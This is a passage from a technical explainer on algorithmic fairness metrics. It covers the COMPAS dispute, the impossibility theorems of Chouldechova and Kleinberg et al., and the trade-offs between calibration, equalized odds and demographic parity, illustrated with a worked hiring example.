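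The larger difficulty is that somebody has to define d. One applicant may have ten years of unbroken experience, and another eight years and a two-year break to care for a child. If the definition makes them almost identical, the employer must give them almost the same chance. If it makes the break a major difference, the employer doesn't have to. The formula is the same in both cases, so whoever defines d largely decides which applicants must be treated alike. Hardt and colleagues mention the difficulty of finding a suitable measure. Their own metrics don't need one because they rely on the outcome.

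Ferrara also uses an alternative, maxmin fairness, which needs no measure of similarity. A selection process meets this standard if raising anyone's chance of a good result would lower the chance of someone whose chance was no higher. With 40 interviews for 100 equally suitable applicants, each would get a 40% chance. But someone still has to decide which applicants are equally suitable.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns a different comparison: the same person in a world where they had belonged to another group. In simplified notation, the requirement is

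Ŷ(G ← A, U) = Ŷ(G ← B, U),

where the arrow means "set the group to" and U stands for the person's underlying characteristics, which stay fixed. Everything that results from the group changes with it. If people in group B are more likely to attend schools that don't teach advanced mathematics, the counterfactual applicant might have gone to a different school and have a different CV. This makes the test much broader than changing the name on an application, which leaves the school and the grades as they were.

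To work out what would change, the employer needs a causal model, usually a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The employer cannot derive this model from the data alone. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal structures can produce identical data on groups, outcomes and predictions, even though they may suggest different ideas of what is fair. For instance, group B's applicants may have shorter careers because earlier employers turned them away, or because they are younger on average for reasons unconnected with discrimination. Two experts could each diagram a different explanation, both consistent with the hiring tables, and disagree about whether a model that rewards long careers is fair. Counterfactual fairness is probably more useful for making people state such assumptions than for producing a pass or fail.

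### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, from a model's inputs does not ensure that the model meets any of the group metrics. The formulas for these metrics use only groups, outcomes and the model's results. If its results were the same, the hiring model would pass and fail the same tests whether or not its inputs included a column for the group.

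As the browsing-history example showed, other inputs can stand in for the attribute. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, gives the example of ZIP codes that are correlated with both race and the outcome. Suppose the employer's model uses only the district where an applicant lives, and selects 60% of applicants from the north of a city and 20% from the south. If 750 of group A's applicants and 250 of group B's live in the north, it will select

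0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of group A, and

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of group B.

The model that produced the example's selection rates had no information about anyone's group except their address. Such clues can be hard to spot. *Classification* cites research in which a model predicted people's sex from retinal photographs with very high accuracy.

Deleting inputs would guarantee demographic parity only if the remaining inputs contained no information about the group. The scores would then have the same distribution in both groups. But because the base rates are 50% and 30%, those scores could not match the outcome rates in both groups, so the model would fail calibration within groups.

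As in the COMPAS case, there is also a reason to use the protected attribute in medicine. *Classification* notes that the right medication sometimes depends on race, when race is correlated with an underlying cause. An employer that leaves the attribute out of its model still needs to record it for testing.

### Choices that change the result

Two people can agree on a metric, use the same data and still reach different verdicts. One reason is that they may express the gap as a ratio or as a difference. US employment guidelines use a ratio, while machine-learning researchers often use an absolute difference, which *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls standard. The choice matters most when rates are very low or very high:

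| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 2 points, within a 5-point tolerance | 0.6, fails the four-fifths rule |
| 90% and 75% | 15 points, outside a 5-point tolerance | 0.83, passes the four-fifths rule |

Ratios also change if the employer counts rejections instead of selections. With selection rates of 90% and 75%, the model rejects 10% of one group and 25% of the other, so the less favoured group is 2.5 times as likely to be rejected. The difference is 15 percentage points either way. It seems sensible to report both the ratio and the difference, and to set a tolerance for whichever better reflects the harm.

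The threshold can also change the result. In the detailed scores described above, the rejected applicants scored 0.2 or 0.04. If the employer had more interview places and lowered its threshold to 0.1, the model would select everyone in group A, and everyone in group B except the 500 with the lowest scores. Its true positive rate would be 100% in group A and 280/300, or 93%, in group B. That gap of 6.7 points would fail the 5-point tolerance for equal opportunity that the model passed before, even though the scores are the same. The employer should therefore test the threshold it uses and test again whenever that changes. Smola and Smola's definitions of independence and separation for scores are stricter, since they require equal rates at every threshold.

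The result also depends on the comparison group. The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest selection rate, but *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists a version of demographic parity that uses the overall rate. In the hiring example, the overall rate is 40%, so group B's shortfall is 10 points instead of 20, and its ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.6. If group B made up 90% of applicants, the overall rate would be 32% and the ratio would be 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. A large group's disadvantage can thus look smaller than it is, because the group pulls down the average it is compared with. Using the highest rate can be misleading when groups are small. If a third group had five applicants and the model selected four, its rate would be 80%, and group A would have an impact ratio of 0.625.

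An employer can also restrict the comparison to people who are alike in some respect, such as level of education. This is reasonable if the job requires that education. If it doesn't, the comparison can conceal discrimination. *Classification* gives the example of an employer that imposes excessive educational requirements because one group is less likely to meet them. Its selection rates might look equal among applicants with the same education.

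Finally, the result depends on whether selection is a benefit or a burden. Suppose the hiring tables described a tax authority's fraud check, with "selected" meaning investigated and "suitable" meaning fraudulent. The model would still pass equal opportunity because it would catch 80% of fraudsters in each group. But honest people in group A would have reason to complain about their higher false positive rate, since they would be investigated more often than honest people in group B. The impact ratio would also have to compare the shares of people not investigated, which would be 50% in group A and 70% in group B, giving group A a ratio of 0.71.

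Lenders commonly call a default the "positive" outcome, so a false positive is someone they wrongly expect to default, and a false negative is someone they wrongly expect to repay. A risk plan can avoid confusion over these labels by describing what happens to the person, for example "refused a loan they would have repaid".

An employer cannot avoid these choices by testing every metric it can find, because that would not certify the model as fair. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria will still violate some other one. That violation may be something nobody minds, such as a difference in average commuting distance. Many familiar metrics also conflict when base rates differ, so adding metrics can make the full list impossible to satisfy.

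### Matching the metric to the use

The available data often narrow the choice of metric. A lender can check predictive parity from its own repayment records, but to check equal opportunity it would also need to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The table includes predictive equality, the false-positive half of equalized odds, because it is often the most relevant metric when being selected is a burden.

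| Metric | Question it answers | Data needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does the model select the same share of each group? | Numbers of applicants and selections, by group | Hiring, as a first check for adverse impact |
| Equal opportunity | Do suitable people have the same chance in each group? | True outcomes for selected and rejected people, or a sample of both | Hiring; credit, if the lender can estimate outcomes for people it refused |
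| Predictive equality | Does the model wrongly select the same share of each group? | True outcomes for everyone, or a random sample that includes people not selected | Fraud checks, to protect honest people |
| Equalized odds | Are both error rates the same in each group? | True outcomes for everyone, or a sample | Medicine, where missed cases and false alarms both do harm |
| Predictive parity | Are selected people equally likely to have the outcome in each group? | True outcomes for selected people only | Medicine; fraud checks, as the share of investigations that find fraud |
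| Calibration within groups | Does a score mean the same in each group? | Scores and true outcomes across the whole range | Credit and medicine, where people use scores as probabilities |
| Individual fairness | Do similar people get similar results? | An agreed measure of similarity | Hiring and credit, for reviewing borderline cases |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this person get the same result in another group? | A causal model that people can defend | Credit and hiring, for examining how group membership affects the inputs |

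## Which metrics cannot hold together, and why

When base rates differ between groups, no realistic model can meet certain combinations of these metrics, so a risk plan that lists several of them may be impossible to satisfy. The problem became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Each side judged the tool by a different metric.

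### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica had obtained 2013 and 2014 scores from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as "higher risk". The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

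| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of those rearrested whom COMPAS labelled low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

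ProPublica based its case on the errors. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, reanalysed ProPublica's data and rejected the finding of racial bias, according to *Response to ProPublica*, a notice from equivant, the firm that now sells the software. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that Northpointe's reply relied on predictive parity. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the label was about equally predictive for both groups.

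*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year data set mistakenly included too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values of 63% and 59% are therefore probably too high as well. The error makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence. Better data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which people to compare.

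### The same conflict in 1971

Researchers studying educational and employment tests had reached this point 45 years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether such tests were discriminatory. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a performance for one group. Her definition is close to sufficiency, since it requires a score to mean the same for every group.

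In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from one group. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. The hiring model meets this standard because it selects 500 people from group A, which has 500 suitable applicants, and 300 from group B, which has 300.

COMPAS does not meet this condition. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) applies the same ratio to ProPublica's counts. COMPAS labelled 59% of black defendants higher risk, and 51% were rearrested. It labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, and 39% were rearrested.

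Also in 1971, Richard Darlington put the competing definitions into a common form, using correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, and a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. Each definition then gives a different answer to the question of how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership:

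| Definition | Nearest modern family | Correlation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Sufficiency | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | None | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people who perform equally well | Separation | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all | Independence | 0 |

If the test predicted performance perfectly (a correlation of 1), every definition except "no link at all" would allow 0.2. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if prediction is perfect or group membership is uncorrelated with performance. The 2016 theorems have almost the same two exceptions.

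Other modern metrics date from this period. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal predictive values without recommending them. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the work largely stopped after 1976, as researchers had many definitions but no agreed way to choose between them.

### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Chouldechova reduced the COMPAS dispute to a single equation, which follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, pN are suitable and (1 − p)N are unsuitable. The model selects TPR × pN of the suitable applicants and FPR × (1 − p)N of the unsuitable ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

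The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the proportion between these two numbers. If the PPV is 80%, the selected people include 20 unsuitable ones for every 80 suitable ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people for each suitable one, so

FPR × (1 − p)N = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

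For the hiring model it gives

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20, and

Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086.

These match the tables. The two lines differ only in p/(1 − p), the number of suitable applicants for each unsuitable one. In both groups, the model makes one false selection for every four correct ones, but in group B those mistakes are spread over a larger number of unsuitable people. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

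An employer who wants to change this has to give up something else. If it raises group B's false positive rate to 20% and keeps the true positive rate at 80%, it selects 240 suitable and 140 unsuitable people from group B. The PPV for group B then falls to 240/380, or 63%, compared with 80% in group A. A manager would have good reason to trust the shortlisted candidates from group B less.

The employer could instead keep both PPVs at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 8.6%. It could then select only 43 unsuitable people and 171 suitable ones from group A, so group A's true positive rate would fall from 80% to 34%. The employer could not raise group B's false positive rate to 20% at the same PPV, because it would have to select 560 suitable people along with the 140 unsuitable ones, and group B has only 300 suitable people.

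Chouldechova works through the same options for COMPAS. If a higher-risk label had to be as reliable for black defendants as for white ones (equal PPVs), with matching false positive rates, COMPAS would miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She suggests that unequal PPVs may be the better choice, at least in some cases.

The identity also shows that the difference in base rates accounts for 15 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. With black defendants' base rate but white defendants' PPV and true positive rate, the false positive rate would be 38%, compared with the actual white rate of 23%. Using black defendants' higher true positive rate (72%, against 52% for white defendants) would raise it to 53%, and also using their slightly higher PPV lowers it to the actual 45%.

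That calculation doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because the base rates count arrests. As Chouldechova points out, US police clear only about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If they are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. She also found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 1.7 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and type of charge.

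### Why scores do not avoid the conflict

The identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. An employer might hope to do better by keeping the detailed scores, which contain more information. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score for suitable people in both groups, which they call balance for the positive class;
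- the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups, or balance for the negative class.

The balance conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. They are easier to meet than equal error rates at every threshold because they only require average scores to match. A proof that they fail is therefore a stronger result.

The proof begins with calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and calibration means that 70 of them are suitable. The same is true at every other score, so across a whole group the scores add up to the number of suitable people, and the average score equals the base rate p.

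Now let y be the average score of suitable people and x the average score of unsuitable people. Suitable people make up a share p of the group, so the overall average is also py + (1 − p)x. Therefore

p = py + (1 − p)x.

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. The equation must hold for both base rates, and subtracting one group's version from the other's gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(y − x).

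If the base rates differ, we can divide both sides by p_A − p_B, which leaves y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Every suitable person then gets a score of 1 and every unsuitable person a score of 0, so only a model that never makes a mistake can satisfy all three conditions.

The detailed scores from the previous section show how this works for an imperfect model. In both groups, selected applicants scored 0.8. All rejected applicants in group A scored 0.2, while in group B 200 of them scored 0.2 and 500 scored 0.04. These scores are calibrated, and the averages are as follows:

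| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Suitable applicants | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Suitable applicants get almost the same average score in both groups. The difference in base rates therefore appears almost entirely in the scores of unsuitable applicants, whose average is more than twice as high in group A.

The theorem has one other exception, equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in this case, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though that score is useless for choosing between people. A real model may still treat the groups differently when their base rates are equal.

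Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the data must be close to one of the exceptions, with nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. How close depends on the numbers, and some conflicts are small enough to tolerate. The theorem also applies to human judgement, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. An employer that replaced the model with a panel of recruiters who rated each applicant from 0 to 1 would face the same limits.

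### The conflicts with demographic parity

Neither side of the COMPAS dispute argued for demographic parity, which would have meant labelling the same share of each group higher risk. Chouldechova says this is hard to justify when predicting reoffending. Demographic parity also conflicts with both equalized odds and calibration. This matters in hiring, where demographic parity is often the first thing a regulator checks.

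The conflict with equalized odds follows from the selection rate. A model selects a share TPR of the suitable people and a share FPR of the unsuitable ones, so

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If both error rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B).

*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) gives the result in this form. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR. In the second case, an unsuitable applicant is as likely to be selected as a suitable one.

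Suppose the hiring model had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It would select 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The 12-point difference is the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2, the difference between the true and false positive rates. The impact ratio would be 0.76, closer to the four-fifths threshold than the original model's 0.6, but the model would still fail the rule despite meeting equalized odds exactly. McNamara proves that for any imperfect model that is better than a lottery, equalized odds makes the gap in selection rates smaller than the gap in base rates but never closes it.

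As a result, improving a model that meets equalized odds makes its selection rates less equal. As TPR − FPR rises towards 1, the gap in selection rates grows from 12 points towards the 20-point difference between the base rates. An employer that tracks both metrics can expect this wider gap, which is not a sign that the new model is more biased.

Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, while demographic parity for scores requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, a calibrated model's average scores are also 50% and 30%, so the model fails demographic parity even if its predictions are perfect.

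### Which metrics can hold together

A common summary of these results, that a model cannot satisfy three fairness metrics at once, understates the problem in one way and overstates it in another.

Any two of the three families of fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ, and Smola and Smola give the exact condition for each pair. Independence and separation hold together only if the score carries no information about the outcome. Separation and sufficiency hold together only if the score is perfect. Independence and sufficiency never hold together.

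Single equalities from different families of fairness metrics can often hold together. Separation and sufficiency each contain more than one equality, and an employer may need only one of these, such as equal opportunity, which is half of equalized odds. Sufficiency, applied to decisions, requires the share of suitable people to be the same across groups among those selected, and also among those rejected.

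The hiring model, for example, satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity. It must also satisfy Thorndike's ratio, because the PPV multiplied by the number selected per suitable person always equals the true positive rate. If two of these three numbers are equal across groups, the third is too. Miconi notes that this combination is possible, but that it leaves groups with unequal false positive rates and unequal shares of suitable people among those rejected.

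Demographic parity can also coexist with predictive parity. If the employer selected 300 people from each group, 240 of them suitable, the selection rates would both be 30% and the PPVs both 80%. But group A has more suitable applicants, so they would be less likely to be selected than suitable applicants in group B, with a true positive rate of 48% (240/500) compared with 80% (240/300).

It could also combine demographic parity with equal opportunity by selecting 500 people from group B, of whom 240 are suitable and 260 are not. Both groups would then have selection rates of 50% and true positive rates of 80%, but fewer than half of the people shortlisted from group B would be suitable.

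Some other common statements about these conflicts also need correcting.

Predictive parity and equalized odds can hold together even if the model is imperfect. The identity allows this when the model never selects an unsuitable person, because the PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. A very cautious model that selected half the suitable people in each group and nobody else would satisfy both metrics and still reject 400 suitable applicants. It would fail full sufficiency, because one in three rejected applicants would be suitable in group A and about one in six in group B. This exception has little practical use, but it shows that the theorem about scores and the identity about decisions are different results.

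Chouldechova explains that a calibrated score may not satisfy predictive parity, because the people above a threshold can have different mixtures of scores in the two groups. If the employer lowered the threshold to 0.1, it would select everyone in group A, half of them suitable. In group B it would select the 500 people who scored 0.8 or 0.2, of whom 280, or 56%, are suitable. The PPVs would differ by 6 points even though the scores are calibrated.

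For a similar reason, a calibrated score does not rule out equal selection rates. The employer could select the 500 highest scorers in each group by using a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B. The scores would still be calibrated, and both selection rates would be 50%. The impossibility concerns equal distributions of scores, and this employer equalises only the decisions. To do so, it has to accept group B applicants who score 0.2 and reject group A applicants with the same score, which may be unlawful. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) mentions work by Reich and Vijaykumar that takes the same approach to error rates, requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates.

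Part of the confusion comes from names that have more than one meaning. Stewart and colleagues point out that "equalised odds" sometimes means equal average scores and sometimes the stricter requirement that the whole distribution of scores match among people with the same outcome. Miconi uses "calibration" for Thorndike's ratio, while other writers use it when a score has the same meaning in each group but is not an accurate probability. A risk plan should give the formula as well as the name.

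The theorems show only that some gap must exist on some metric, not that the gap in a particular model is as small as it could be or that the right people bear it. A company might still cite them to excuse its model's unequal error rates as inevitable. Miconi warns against using the theorems as a cover for obvious injustices.

### Weaker requirements

Since the full conditions conflict, researchers have asked whether slightly weaker ones would fit together. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and gave up one half of equalized odds. Their measure of false negatives is 1 − y, the amount by which the average score of suitable people falls short of 1. Their measure of false positives is x, the average score of unsuitable people. Rearranging the equation p = py + (1 − p)x gives

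1 − y = (1 − p)/p × x.

On a graph of 1 − y against x, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin. The slope is 1 for group A and 7/3 for group B, so the lines meet only at the origin, where the model is perfect. This also proves the theorem, and it shows that an employer can still match the groups on one measure by moving a group along its line.

Moving towards zero requires better predictions, which may not be available. Moving away from zero is easy, because the employer can withhold information by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated but become less informative.

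In the hiring example, suitable applicants have an average score of 0.680 in group A and 0.669 in group B. To equalise these averages, the employer would replace the scores of about 59 randomly chosen applicants, out of the 1,000 in group A, with 0.5. A suitable applicant could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and lose an interview, while nobody in group B would score higher. The gap between the groups' unsuitable applicants would widen slightly, because their average in group A would rise from 0.32 to 0.33.

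This method cannot equalise the averages for unsuitable applicants. Even if the employer ignored everything it knew about group B's members and gave them all the base rate of 0.3, the unsuitable ones would average 0.3, still below group A's 0.32. The method works only if the worse-predicted group's error measure is lower than the other group's would be if everyone in that other group got its base rate.

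Pleiss and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than the lottery if the employer cannot improve its predictions for the worse-predicted group. They call their own method unsatisfactory, particularly for health care and criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. That seems right for hiring too, because few employers would want to tell a strong candidate that they had deliberately ignored her application to balance average error rates.

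Stewart and colleagues instead kept both balance conditions and weakened calibration to base rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in each group. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4 would satisfy base rate tracking, because both averages are 0.1 too high. These scores are not calibrated, so the requirement is weaker than calibration.

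Base rate tracking still conflicts with the balance conditions unless base rates are equal or the score is perfect. The earlier proof used calibration only to establish that the groups' average scores differ by exactly as much as their base rates. Base rate tracking guarantees this too, so the rest of the proof still applies. An employer therefore cannot avoid the conflict by accepting scores that are too high or too low overall, if it still wants the average error to be the same in both groups.

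Stewart and colleagues state the same result for a ratio version, which requires the average score divided by the base rate to be equal across groups. This version has another exception, which they do not list. If every suitable applicant scored 0.5 and everyone else scored 0, the average would be half the base rate in both groups, 0.25 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The balance conditions would also hold, even though the score is not perfect. As with the very cautious model, this exception requires that no unsuitable applicant gets a positive score.

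### Pairs of metrics

The table assumes that base rates differ. "Balanced scores" means equal average scores among suitable people and equal average scores among unsuitable people.

| Pair | Compatible? | Exception or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | No | Except when selection is unrelated to suitability, as in a lottery |
| Equal distributions of scores and calibration within groups | No | No exception |
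| Calibration within groups and balanced scores | No | Except when the score is perfect |
| Base rate tracking (difference form) and balanced scores | No | Except when the score is perfect |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | No | Except when everyone selected is suitable, or nobody is |
| Predictive parity and equal opportunity | Yes | False positive rates differ, unless both are zero |
| Predictive parity and predictive equality | Yes, within limits | True positive rates differ, unless there are no false positives |
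| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Yes, within limits | True positive rates differ |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | PPVs differ, and so do false positive rates unless selection is a lottery |
| Calibration within groups and one half of balanced scores | Sometimes | The employer may have to replace some people's scores at random |
| Calibrated scores and decisions with equal selection rates | Yes | Usually requires a different threshold for each group |

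## Deciding between conflicting metrics

An employer that cannot meet two metrics at once has to decide how far to miss each of them. The model's accuracy and the make-up of the applicant pool determine which combinations of shortfalls are mathematically possible. Choosing among those combinations is a moral question on which philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree.

### How much the employer must give up

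The impossibility theorems establish that some gap must exist. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large it must be. Their equation applies to any score that is calibrated overall: of all the people who score s, a share s has the true outcome, although that share may differ between groups. For such a score,

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)].

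Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' shares of suitable people at the same score. The mean squared error, which measures inaccuracy, is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 if they are suitable, 0 if not). The last factor is group A's share of the suitable applicants minus its share of the unsuitable ones. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

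The hiring model's decisions can serve as a score with two values. Of the 800 people it selects from both groups together, 640 are suitable, so everyone selected scores 0.8. Of the 1,200 it rejects, 160 are suitable, so everyone rejected scores 0.133. The mean squared error is

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.133 × 0.867 = 0.1333.

Group A supplies 62.5% of the suitable applicants and 41.7% of the unsuitable ones, a difference of 0.2083. The budget is therefore 0.1333 × 0.2083 = 0.0278, and the model spends it as follows:

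| Comparison between groups | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of suitable applicants | 0 | 0.0938 | 0 |
| Average score of unsuitable applicants | 0.0762 | 0.1458 | 0.0111 |
| Share suitable among those selected | 0 | 0.0938 | 0 |
| Share suitable among those rejected | 0.1143 | 0.1458 | 0.0167 |
| Total | | | 0.0278 |

Each row's weight is the share of all applicants who are in that row, multiplied by group A's share of the row and by group B's share of the row.

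The base rates differ by 20 percentage points, so if the scores were calibrated within groups, the groups' average scores would also differ by 20 points. If the scores were balanced instead, suitable applicants would average 0.667 in both groups and unsuitable ones 0.222, and the group averages would differ by only 8.9 points. The employer has to choose how to split the 11.1-point difference between departing from calibration and departing from balance. The hiring model's average scores differ by 13.3 points, which is 4.4 more than under balance and 6.7 less than under calibration.

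For a given pool of applicants, the employer can reduce the total of miscalibration and imbalance only by predicting better. Suppose an improved model selected 450 suitable and 50 unsuitable people from group A, and 270 suitable and 30 unsuitable people from group B. The total would fall from 0.0278 to 0.0153, and the gap in false positive rates would halve, from 11.4 points to 5.7. Making the model less accurate would increase the total. For example, the employer could equalize both error rates by adding 80 unsuitable people from group B to the original model's selections. This would remove the imbalance but raise the total to 0.0325, all of it miscalibration.

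Elzayn and Goldin tested this on four standard data sets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of inputs, and the total fell with the error, which follows from the equation by algebra. In a more informative second experiment, they applied fairness methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the total. On COMPAS, a penalty on the gap among people who were rearrested reversed the direction of the gap among everyone else.

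The budget would be a poor tolerance for a risk plan. Its terms can be positive or negative, so a gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B and leave a total of zero. The weights also mean that gaps in small groups add very little to the total. If only 100 people from group B had applied, with the same rates as before, the budget would fall from 0.0278 to 0.0103 even though the model treated neither group any better.

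The equation also changes when the outcome is not yes or no. If the employer predicted a performance rating between 0 and 1, a more accurate model could have a larger budget, and the conflict between calibration and balance could vanish. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model's inputs show only whether a person's rating is above or below 0.5, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the rating. The model is calibrated and balanced even though it is imperfect and the groups' average ratings differ. Real data are unlikely to be this neat. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if a group's share of people only rises, or only falls, as the rating increases, provided the average prediction never changes faster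 than the rating itself.

### What a small tolerance allows

Few risk plans demand exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the possible combinations, in whole percentages and across all pairs of base rates, in which a model's false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values were nearly equal between two groups. Exact equality allowed 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, while a tolerance of 10 points allowed 199,314. A tolerance of 5 points allowed many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

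The hiring example, with base rates of 50% and 30%, is at the edge of this range, and a solution just exists. The employer could leave group B's results alone and select 378 suitable and 67 unsuitable people from group A, instead of 400 and 100:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75.6% | 80.0% | 4.4 points |
| False positive rate | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.8 points |
| Positive predictive value | 84.9% | 80.0% | 4.9 points |

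All three gaps would be within 5 points, but this would hardly be an improvement. Twenty-two suitable people in group A would lose their interviews, and nobody in group B would gain one. The impact ratio would rise only from 0.6 to 0.67. The model would also not meet the employer's risk plan, which requires the gap in true positive rates to be within 5 points after adding the margin of error.

Bell and colleagues then examined 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people in real data, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and the US census. In 29 of them, there was at least one selection size at which the ratio between groups was 0.8 to 1.2 on all three metrics and the overall positive predictive value did not fall. Low base rates were a bigger obstacle than large differences between groups' rates. No solution existed for high or low marks in the German exam, where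 the rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones. For commuting times in the US census, the rates for racial groups differed by slightly more but were closer to 50%, and a solution existed when 5% to 55% of people were selected.

An employer should expect worse results than these, because Bell and colleagues chose each selection with everyone's true outcome already known. They showed that an acceptable selection exists, but not how to train a model to find it. Adding groups also makes the task harder. In the census income data, defining groups by both race and sex instead of race alone raised the largest difference in base rates from 19.6 to 29.6 points and reduced the largest workable selection from 50% of people to 35%.

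### Whether only calibration matters

Another response to the conflict is that most of these metrics were never requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues this for every common group metric "except perhaps" calibration within groups. In his example, each person receives a coin marked with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the mark as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and this one ignores the rooms entirely. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks suggest, the results are:

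| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

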